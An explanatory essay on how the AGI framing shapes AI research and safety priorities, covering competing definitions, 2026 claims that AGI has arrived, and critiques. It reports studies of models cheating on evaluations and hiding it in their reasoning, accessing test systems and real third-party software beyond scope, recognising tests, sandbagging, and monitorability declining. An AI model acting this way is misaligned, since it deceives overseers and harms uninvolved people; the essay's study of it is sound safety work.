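# How the artificial general intelligence framing shapes AI research questions and safety priorities

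## What AGI means and how it became a goal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, though researchers dispute the exact definition. Several of the largest AI companies name AGI as their goal, and many researchers and funders describe today's systems as steps towards it. Supporters of this description value the idea of AGI as a goal, a warning, or both. Critics reply that AGI is a poor scientific goal, that the idea serves the companies' interests, or that AI is more like earlier technologies and social institutions than like a mind. The dispute matters in practice because the way people describe a field may affect what its researchers study and which dangers they try to prevent first.

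### Frames and basic terms

A frame is a description of a subject that draws attention to some questions, goals and dangers and away from others. For example, a city council could accurately describe its traffic as a problem of delay or as a problem of injury. If it describes the problem as delay, it will count lost minutes and widen roads, but if it describes the problem as injury, it will count casualties and lower the speed limit.

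When a single distant goal frames a research field, its members want to measure how far away the goal is, funders can ask applicants how a project brings it closer, and work unrelated to it becomes harder to justify. Legg and Veness (2011) wrote in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that without a more precise definition of intelligence, the quest for generally intelligent machines would lack reliable ways to measure progress. Only researchers pursuing that goal have this problem, since a team building a translation program can check the translations.

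The present dispute centres on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Developers have improved them largely through scaling, which means using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. In a typical statement of the problem, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company expects to need new alignment techniques as its models become more powerful. Two research communities study harm from AI. AI safety research developed around loss of control, misuse and large-scale accidents, and AI ethics research around bias, fairness, accountability and harm to people now.

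### From the Dartmouth proposal to OpenAI

The goal of AGI is much older than the term. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon sought funding for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth College, and McCarthy coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" for the proposal. The four conjectured that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the phrase a marketing term even in this first use. It grouped varied problems, from programming languages to artificial neurons, and separated the project from cybernetics, the neighbouring work of Norbert Wiener and colleagues. Bender also complains that the proposers avoided having to support their central claim by calling it a conjecture. That seems harsh, since many research programmes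 begin with a conjecture. But the proposal did set the whole of intelligence as the aim, with particular tasks as steps towards it.

Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Funders lost patience before then. Bender recounts that the United States sharply cut its support after the ALPAC report of 1966, and Britain did the same after the Lighthill report of 1973. Researchers came to call these periods "AI winters". Work on speech, vision and translation continued through them, often without the AI label. By the 1990s, many researchers avoided mentioning human-level machines. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Ben Goertzel, who did mention them, recalls that people "thought you were a nutcase".

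The physicist Mark Gubrud used the words "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a discussion of fully automated military production and operations, but the phrase did not spread. Around 2002, Shane Legg suggested it to Goertzel, who wanted a name for research on thinking machines as opposed to programs for chess or diagnosis. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates its wider popularity to 2007, when Goertzel used it in print. For some years it remained the label of a small community outside the mainstream. Legg then co-founded DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, giving the idea a well-funded laboratory.

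OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research organisation, with Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever among its founders. In April 2018 it published a charter that made AGI the centre of its mission, which was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The term appears twelve times in the short document and shapes its safety commitments as well as its aim. The charter singles out the danger of a race in the late stages of AGI development. OpenAI promised that if another careful, safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so the pledge depends on someone's estimate of how close AGI is.

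In testimony to Congress that same month, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, Clark (2018), said its goal was to ensure that "powerful artificial intelligence" benefits all of humanity, rather than using the term AGI. But the term AGI lasted. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Google DeepMind and Meta have both named AGI as an aim.

### Four definitions

People who use the term AGI have tied it to very different measures. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines machine intelligence mathematically. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, and OpenAI later agreed on a financial definition with Microsoft, its largest backer. François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning benchmarks, proposed a test based on what people can still do more easily than machines.

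| Definition | What it measures | Where AGI begins |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reward earned across all computable environments, with simple ones counting most | No fixed point; the measure is a scale |
| OpenAI's charter | Autonomous performance of economically valuable work | Better than humans at most of it |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's agreement of 2023, as reported | Ability to generate profit | About $100 billion in total |
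| Chollet | Tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI | When nobody can devise new ones |

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would cover people, dogs, robots and chatbots alike, without taking human beings as the yardstick. Their formula gives any agent π a score Υ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

An environment is any setting that a computer program could simulate and that gives the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, which is at most 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, so an environment's weight halves with every extra bit. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent scores well if it can learn to earn rewards in many unfamiliar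 environments, so a program that only plays chess scores poorly.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. No procedure can calculate K exactly for every environment, so, as Legg and Veness acknowledge, turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward, and they proposed an approximation. It is also unclear whether simplicity is the right thing to reward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) favours linking intelligence to decision-making but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The choice matters because a hospital or a law office would take a very long program to simulate, so competence there adds almost nothing to Υ.

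OpenAI's charter has the opposite emphasis, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, competence in hospitals and law offices counts, and skill at abstract games matters only if somebody will pay for it. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work or autonomy. A system could meet this second definition by outscoring people on reasoning tests and still fail the charter's because it can't finish a job without supervision.

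The financial definition of AGI arose because a contract depended on the term. Under OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The programmer Willison (2026) traces this clause through successive announcements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under an agreement made the year before, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that the companies had changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* set out payments that would continue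 through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the clause.

Chollet defines the arrival of AGI as the point when researchers can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Researchers can apply this definition without saying what intelligence is, because they only have to keep looking for such tasks.

All of these except Legg and Hutter's scale place AGI at a single threshold. Google DeepMind researchers have proposed several levels instead. Some critics argue that the lack of an agreed definition damages the science.

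### Does Claude Fable 5.2 qualify?

A current model, which reportedly did three things that few people could do, shows how far apart the definitions of AGI are. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing before its November 2026 release, the model settled two unsolved questions about black holes, produced complete designs for three working electronic devices, and converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check in 30 hours of work.

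Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, can't be used to determine whether Fable 5.2 is AGI. Nobody has a value of Υ for the model or for a human being, and the scale has no point at which AGI begins. At most, the formula could support a ranking, which would depend heavily on small artificial environments unlike anything the model does for its users.

Fable 5.2 falls short of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. The closest available evidence is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real, paid freelance projects and records how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index appeared in October 2025, but still less than half. The index is also more lenient than the charter, because it counts work that only equals a professional's, while the charter requires outperforming humans.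 It also covers only freelance projects done on a computer, which leaves out nursing, building, cooking and most other paid work.

The $100 billion threshold covered only OpenAI's systems, so no Anthropic model could have met it. If Anthropic had signed the same contract, the test would be how much profit Fable 5.2 could bring in, which depends on costs, competitors and prices as well as capability. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 for less than its weaker predecessor, so profit and capability can evidently move in different directions.

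Chollet's test is the hardest to apply because the evidence is changing quickly. ARC-AGI-3, the newest benchmark in the series, consists of games without instructions. At each step the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal moves, and has to work out the rules and the goal. Scores depend on efficiency, and 100% means finishing every level in no more moves than people need when they first meet the game (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The best verified score for a frontier model was 0.51% at the launch in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. By November, Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

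On that setup, the model still does worse than people on tasks they can learn without help, so it is not AGI by Chollet's standard. The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring, since a model can lose points on a level it completes if it takes too many moves. It also depends heavily on the software around the model. Zeng and colleagues had older models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan inside it. The score on the public games rose to 99% with no change to the models. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard with an open model running on a single graphics card. Even a perfect score would not show that a model is AGI, because Chollet's condition is that nobody can devise the next benchmark.

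Other definitions lead to different answers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business scholar Mollick (2026) asked whether Fable 5.2 is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. This standard leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. Mollick answered "almost". The model is often expert, but it still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks, a pattern Mollick calls "jagged AGI".

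### How people used the word in 2026

In February 2026, four academics in philosophy, linguistics, and computer and data science argued in *Nature* that existing AI systems are already generally intelligent, by reasonable standards and with fair comparisons. Their commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), cites gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scientific hypotheses that experiments had confirmed, and a Turing test, in which judges converse by text and try to tell machine from human. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they correctly identified the real humans.

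This is strong evidence against the view that language models can do only what their makers specifically prepared them for. It is weaker evidence that they meet the charter's definition, because five-minute conversations and exam problems do not show that a system can carry a job through to the end. One published objection is that comparing minds and models by their outputs overlooks a difference between them, since engineers designed the models and know the principles on which they operate, while the workings of the human mind remain partly unknown. That is a reason to hesitate over the word "intelligence", but it does not count against any of the four definitions above, which all concern what a system achieves rather than how.

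The best-known declaration that AGI had arrived came when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and thought "it might be about this model". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports that Brockman left readers to judge for themselves, then added, "I think we're there."

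Journalists disagreed about whether the company had made the claim. Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, wrote that OpenAI considered Astra the likely onset of AGI, and cited the charter's definition. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, wrote that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. Constantin compared the same remarks with OpenAI's other definition, systems generally smarter than humans. The claim's plausibility depends on the definition. In Anthropic's comparison, Astra scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, far from the charter's standard of outperforming people at most paid work. No agreed test can show whether it is "generally smarter" than people. Brockman's statement also carried little contractual risk by then, whereas a year earlier a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI could have altered Microsoft's rights.

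Part of the confusion comes from treating generality and ability as one property. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, says in Musser's article that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. If generality is enough, AGI arrived with those models, as Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less data. Goertzel tried Astra and found it faster than himself but without a creative spark.

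Agüera y Arcas adds that many people who now say "AGI" really mean superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly every mental task. Company language has begun to shift the same way. OpenAI's 2018 charter does not contain the word "superintelligence", while *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, mentions AGI only twice. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) treated the new text as a turn away from AGI and towards questions of power. Word counts from two documents are thin evidence of a wider change, and Altman kept the old mission sentence, with AGI in it. But he warned of a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, whereas the charter had warned of a race to build AGI.

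## The case for keeping AGI as a goal and a warning

Defenders of the idea of AGI claim that researchers should try to build it, and that everyone should prepare for it because somebody may build it. Neither claim depends on the other, though people often treat them as one. Someone can support preparing for AGI without wanting it built, just as hospitals prepare for epidemics that nobody wants.

Some of the researchers most concerned with preparation have looked for ways to avoid AGI or delay it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes several. Eric Drexler suggested that AI research could reach superhuman ability through a growing set of specialised tools, without anyone building an agent that makes long-term plans. Another proposal was a tripwire, a reward scheme that would lead a system to destroy itself once it was intelligent enough to work out how, so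 that superintelligence wouldn't arrive before people were ready. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests companies' models for dangers without trying to build AGI itself. These examples show that work on AGI safety can proceed without AGI as a goal, though they don't show how many safety researchers reject that goal.

### Unity, ambition and measurable progress

A north-star goal is a single distant goal that guides a whole field. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, write that human-level intelligence has been such a goal for many AI researchers since the Dartmouth proposal. One argument for keeping it is that it unifies the field. Vision and language researchers who both want general systems will ask whether their methods work on each other's problems, and they have less reason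 to ask if they only want better products. Even *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which argues against the goal, allows that the field might find a unifying aim useful, and proposes supporting and benefiting human beings. Because that aim is hard to dispute, it would do little to help a funder choose between two projects.

The argument from ambition is that nobody can list in advance everything people will want a system to do, so systems need to be able to learn new skills. Morris and colleagues conclude that this ability is essential to generality, and a field that aimed only at particular products might neglect it. Laboratories that adopted AGI as a goal have a record that gives this argument mixed support. OpenAI built general language models, but DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists, does only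 that task.

An ambitious goal can still mislead researchers who can't tell whether they are getting closer to it. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to solve this by replacing the single threshold for AGI with a series of levels, similar to those engineers use to grade self-driving cars.

### Levels of AGI

The scheme has two axes, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. For English writing, those people are adults who are fluent and literate in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches that standard. Morris and colleagues count mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but don't require physical ones. They judge what a system can do, regardless of how it works or whether anyone uses it.

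| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Crowd workers completing tasks through a website |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
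| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None; this would be superintelligence |

A general system's level depends on the standard it reaches on most tasks, so excelling at a few does not raise it. In September 2023 the leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall because they did worse at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Most older definitions of AGI correspond roughly to Competent, and the one in OpenAI's charter to Exceptional. If Mollick is right that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, it is probably at least Competent.

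That placement is a guess, because Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark. They left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass, saying only that the share would be very high but probably below 100%, and that testers would have to keep adding new tasks. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Morris calls the scheme "a very practical, empirical definition". It does give people a practical vocabulary, since they can now disagree about whether a model is Competent or Expert instead of whether it is AGI, but it won't be empirical until somebody builds the test.

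A separate scale describes autonomy, meaning how people and the system divide the work. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. For example, an airline with a perfect autopilot could still train pilots without it.

| Autonomy | Who does what | AI likely to make it workable | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A person does everything | None | Those that exist already |
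| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disrupted industries |
| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Attachment to AI as if to a person, rapid social change |
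| 4. Expert | AI leads and a person guides it or does subtasks | Expert AGI | Mass job loss, loss of purpose |
| 5. Agent | AI works by itself | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentrated power |

Morris and colleagues also link risks to levels of capability. Below the Expert level, they expect most harm to come from what people do with AI, by accident or on purpose. Expert AGI would make fewer mistakes but displace more workers. They place most existential risk (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) at the Exceptional level and above, where a system might deceive its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal. One advantage of this approach is that policymakers can act on nearer dangers while AGI is still some way off.

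The predicted order has not held up well, though. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that people increasingly use AI systems as agents for long tasks, and that developers can't yet guarantee that the agents will behave as intended. Misalignment has therefore appeared in models that, on Mollick's estimate, are below Exceptional. People gave the models autonomy before the models reached the level that was supposed to unlock it. This supports Morris and colleagues' decision to keep autonomy on its own scale, and counts against using the capability levels to predict when dangers will appear.

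### Transformative AI

Another way to repair the concept is to define the target by its effects. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes society on a very large scale, whether or not it resembles a human mind. The change is often compared to the Industrial Revolution. Morris and colleagues quote Anthropic's stated mission of ensuring that "transformative AI helps people and society". This definition includes a narrow system that makes most diseases curable but excludes a chatbot that passes every exam without changing society.

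The definition suits a government deciding what to prepare for, since it names what the government cares about. But anyone who waits for proof of transformation will get the warning only after it has happened. Law, cost or custom can also keep a capable system out of use for years, which is why Morris and colleagues reject definitions that depend on deployment. The effects may also be hard to measure. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, notes that some people who have thought hard about the subject expect enormous changes that economic statistics might not show. She prefers indicators such as energy use. Transformative AI is also an awkward research target, because engineers control only some of the causes of a social transformation. Critics of the AGI goal argue that changing the definition in this way does not go far enough.

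### Why start before AGI exists?

The case for keeping AGI as a warning is that some failures become possible, or dangerous, only when a system is very capable. A weak program, for example, can't deceive its operators for long. Research on preventing such failures takes years. If developers start it only once dangerous systems exist, they will have to either use those systems without safeguards or hold them back until the safeguards are ready, perhaps while competitors continue. So some of the work has to begin early, when nobody knows exactly what the systems will look like.

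Everitt and colleagues support the first step with Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. When two agents have incompatible goals in the same environment, the more capable one usually gets its way. Everitt and colleagues also draw on two ideas from earlier writers. The first is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a system will not acquire good goals simply by becoming more intelligent. The second is convergent instrumental goals, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to do the same few things, such as gathering resources, improving themselves and staying in operation. A goal that sounds harmless could therefore bring a very capable system into conflict with people, even though the same goal would cause no alarm in a weak system.

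"AGI Safety Literature Review" compares preparing for AGI to a city requiring earthquake-safe buildings even though an earthquake is unlikely. The comparison justifies spending something on a small chance of catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the spending will help. Earthquake engineers have records of past earthquakes and can shake a model building, whereas Everitt and colleagues concede that AGI researchers in 2018 could only guess at the technology. Some of the guesses were good, and developers later trained chatbots with versions of a method the review describes, then a year old, in which people compared short video clips of a system's behaviour and the system learned from their preferences. Much of the other work in the review concerns AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, and applies less obviously to language models.

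Uncertainty about dates strengthens the case for starting early. The surveys in the review gave median estimates between 2040 and 2061 for AGI or something close to it, but in 2026 OpenAI's president was already welcoming reporters to the AGI era. Whether or not that was premature, a researcher who had relied on those medians would have been poorly prepared for the models that companies now sell.

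### The problems named in 2018

Everitt and colleagues found seven groups of problems that recurred across the field's research agendas:

- **Value specification:** giving a system the right goals, including rewards that it can't satisfy by a shortcut.
- **Reliability:** making sure that it keeps pursuing those goals, even if it can modify itself.
- **Corrigibility:** making sure that it lets people correct it or shut it down.
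- **Security:** protecting it against attackers and deceptive inputs.
- **Safe learning:** avoiding disastrous mistakes during training.
- **Intelligibility:** understanding why it makes its decisions.
- **Societal consequences:** handling the legal, economic, political and military effects.

They also listed five problems that had received less attention. A system might create subagents, such as copies of itself that keep running after people shut down the original. The way it forms beliefs might let imagined agents influence its decisions. The other three are cases where standard theory might fail, namely a machine that is part of the world it acts on, many copies acting at once, and a system reasoning about its own reasoning.

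AI systems were already taking reward shortcuts when the review was written. It cites a boat-racing program that went in circles and crashed into obstacles instead of winning, because its designers had made a small mistake in specifying the reward. Eight years later, the same failure is common in the most capable models. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, testers gave models hacking challenges with explicit limits and used another language model to look for breaches. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, though nobody had prompted it to. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. When a configuration error made one task impossible, a model tried to get into AISI's own testing systems, setting off a security alert but doing no damage.

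Intelligibility has also become a practical problem. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives people something to check, but AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives evidence of one cause. It describes a small training run, separate from any product, in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts taken without any mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the training method was the cause, so developers may be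 able to avoid this particular failure at any level of capability.

### Models that suspect a test

None of the twelve headings in the 2018 list covers a model that recognises when people are testing it. The review describes a proposal to catch misbehaviour early by running a system through simulated ethics tests for as long as it is in use, but this safeguard loses much of its value if the system can recognise the simulations. Everitt and colleagues did warn that the biggest problem might be one nobody had thought of.

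Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2 by having an investigator examine the model's internal activity during its behavioural audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema also criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how much to discount the audit's results.

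An incident in July 2026 suggests that the direction can be surprising. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking challenge, with the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into software maintained by someone uninvolved in the test, though AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real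 people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

Here the belief that nothing was real went with worse behaviour, whereas the usual worry is that a model will behave well while it suspects a test and badly afterwards. Testers therefore can't correct for test awareness simply by assuming that models behave better in audits than in real use. A model's stated belief may also not be the real reason it acted, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such actions as important evidence of misalignment even when the reasoning mentions a simulation. The evidence is more ambiguous when testers gave the model the false belief. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told, wrongly, that they were in a simulation without internet access. A search that began with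 about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

### How well the warning has held up

Some of the problems on the 2018 list had still not appeared when researchers last reported on them. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, says that models could deliberately underperform when prompted to, but that there was no evidence that they did so spontaneously or tried to copy themselves. That was in January, and the field changes quickly. The problem of imagined agents influencing a system's beliefs remains theoretical, and the review described it as unclear whether this would affect any practical system.

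The problems that did appear complicate the argument for early work. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, and the boat-racing program had almost no general ability. Researchers can therefore study many of these failures in existing models, without any picture of AGI, although shortcuts can do more damage and are harder to catch as capability grows. The need to look further ahead rests on the possibility of abrupt change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its assessment that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

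The claim that research takes years has held up better, since safety researchers had identified reward shortcuts by 2018 and still have no reliable fix. But there are signs of faster progress. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If the improvement lasts, developers may be able to fix some failures fairly quickly once they have real models to experiment on. Such an improvement is harder to verify, however, when models can recognize that they are being tested.

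Warnings can also be useful over much shorter periods. In May 2026 AISI published a forecast, based on interviews with 25 experts, of how people might lose the ability to oversee AI systems, which it summarised in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI both made the forecast and checked it, which calls for some caution. Still, the testers knew from the forecast what to measure, and they didn't need a definition of AGI to use it.

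### Driving towards the Bay Area

In June 2026 the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whose proposal that AI systems debate each other appears in the 2018 review, answered the objection that AGI is too poorly defined to be a useful goal or warning. He compared it to the Bay Area. People disagree about where the Bay Area ends, but somebody driving there from Chicago can ignore the disagreement and head west. Similarly, a researcher in 2005 could work towards general systems, or worry about them, without choosing a definition, because every definition described something far beyond the systems that existed.

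Toner agrees that this was true in the past. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas that was useful to point at from a distance. But she argues that AI is now inside the cloud, so more specific terms are needed.

The comparison also breaks down because a road has one distance, while the definitions of AGI measure different things. It fits AGI as a goal better than AGI as a warning. A traveler to the Bay Area can work out the details on arrival, but not after promising to stop at its edge, which requires knowing where the edge is. OpenAI's pledge to help a rival that is close to AGI similarly requires knowing where AGI begins.

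Toner proposes naming the specific event one expects to change everything and explaining why. Her examples include AI that fully automates AI research, which could set off very rapid improvement; AI as adaptable as people, which could cause permanent mass unemployment; and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy or chips. Events like these don't work well as slogans for a whole field, but a company can write a test for one and decide in advance what to do if a model passes. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for automated AI research, which the company revised in August 2026.

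## The case that AGI is a bad goal for research

Morris and colleagues want to repair the idea of AGI so that it can keep guiding research, but *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that something else should guide it. This position paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning draws on existing literature and reports no new experiment.

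The sixteen authors come from universities in the United States, France and Germany, from research institutes, and from companies. Two work for Google. Hendrix (2025) interviewed three of them in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* The project began in spring 2023, when the computer scientist Talia Ringer suggested that a large group write a critique of AGI. The group wrote it for technical researchers, who may not care about debates over big words. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, the first author, had little interest in AGI at first and was surprised to find many accounts of it thoughtful.

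The paper describes six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals. All six concern problems that AI research already had, and the paper argues that talk of AGI makes each one worse. An example of a trap therefore supports this argument only if talk of AGI contributed to the problem.

### Illusion of consensus

People fall into this trap when they share a word and assume that they share a goal. "AGI" appears so often in newspapers, research papers and marketing that people think they know what it means and don't ask which goal they are agreeing to. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, gives the example of a conversation between the columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. They first described AGI as a system that does basically anything a person could do at a computer, but better. They then weakened this to "extraordinarily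 capable" systems, strengthened it to systems that can do almost any cognitive task, and ended with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio, who is one of the sixteen authors, notes that calculators and automated telephone switchboards would meet that last description.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to disagreement only when a shared word hides it. Disagreement about what privacy means, for example, helps the concept adapt to new technology. Hidden disagreement describes Klein and Buchanan fairly well but AI researchers less well, since papers about AGI so often begin by saying that nobody agrees what it is. The paper exempts Morris and colleagues from this trap in a footnote. The illusion of agreement probably does more harm among politicians and journalists, who were not the paper's intended readers.

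### Supercharging bad science

The vagueness of AGI, the authors argue, worsens three confusions that already weaken AI research.

The first is underspecification. Researchers who don't say exactly what they are trying to build or measure can't design an experiment that might prove them wrong. They also can't establish external validity, meaning that a measurement corresponds to the real thing it is supposed to capture. The paper's example is a 2022 study that credited a model with "imagination" because it could link particular objects to a more general visual context. The researchers used an everyday word without considering whether the model was doing what people do when they imagine.

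Researchers also confuse science with engineering. A working tool is enough for an engineer, but a scientist needs to know whether it works for the reason proposed. In Salvaggio's comparison, a bridge that bears the weight shows that its engineers succeeded, but it doesn't confirm that bridges understand gravity. Many machine learning papers present a tool and its benchmark scores without stating which hypothesis the scores test or what result would have counted against it.

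The remaining confusion is between exploratory research, which looks for ideas in unfamiliar territory, and confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis chosen beforehand. Suppose a team tries a model on forty kinds of puzzle and notices that it does well on the six that involve analogies. This gives the team a reason to test the model on new analogy puzzles. If the team instead publishes the six results as proof that the model reasons by analogy, it presents an exploratory finding as a confirmed one, and the result may be luck. *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann et al., 2024) argues that most experimental work in the field is presented as confirmatory when it is really exploratory. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that describing a result as progress towards AGI makes it even harder for readers to work out what the hypothesis was.

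For evidence, they rely heavily on *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024), which does report experiments. The paper challenges a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who gave place names to language models, including Llama 2, and recorded the models' internal activity. Gurnee and Tegmark then fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict each place's latitude and longitude from that activity. The predictions formed a recognisable map, and the study went viral as evidence that language models had learned literal maps of the world.

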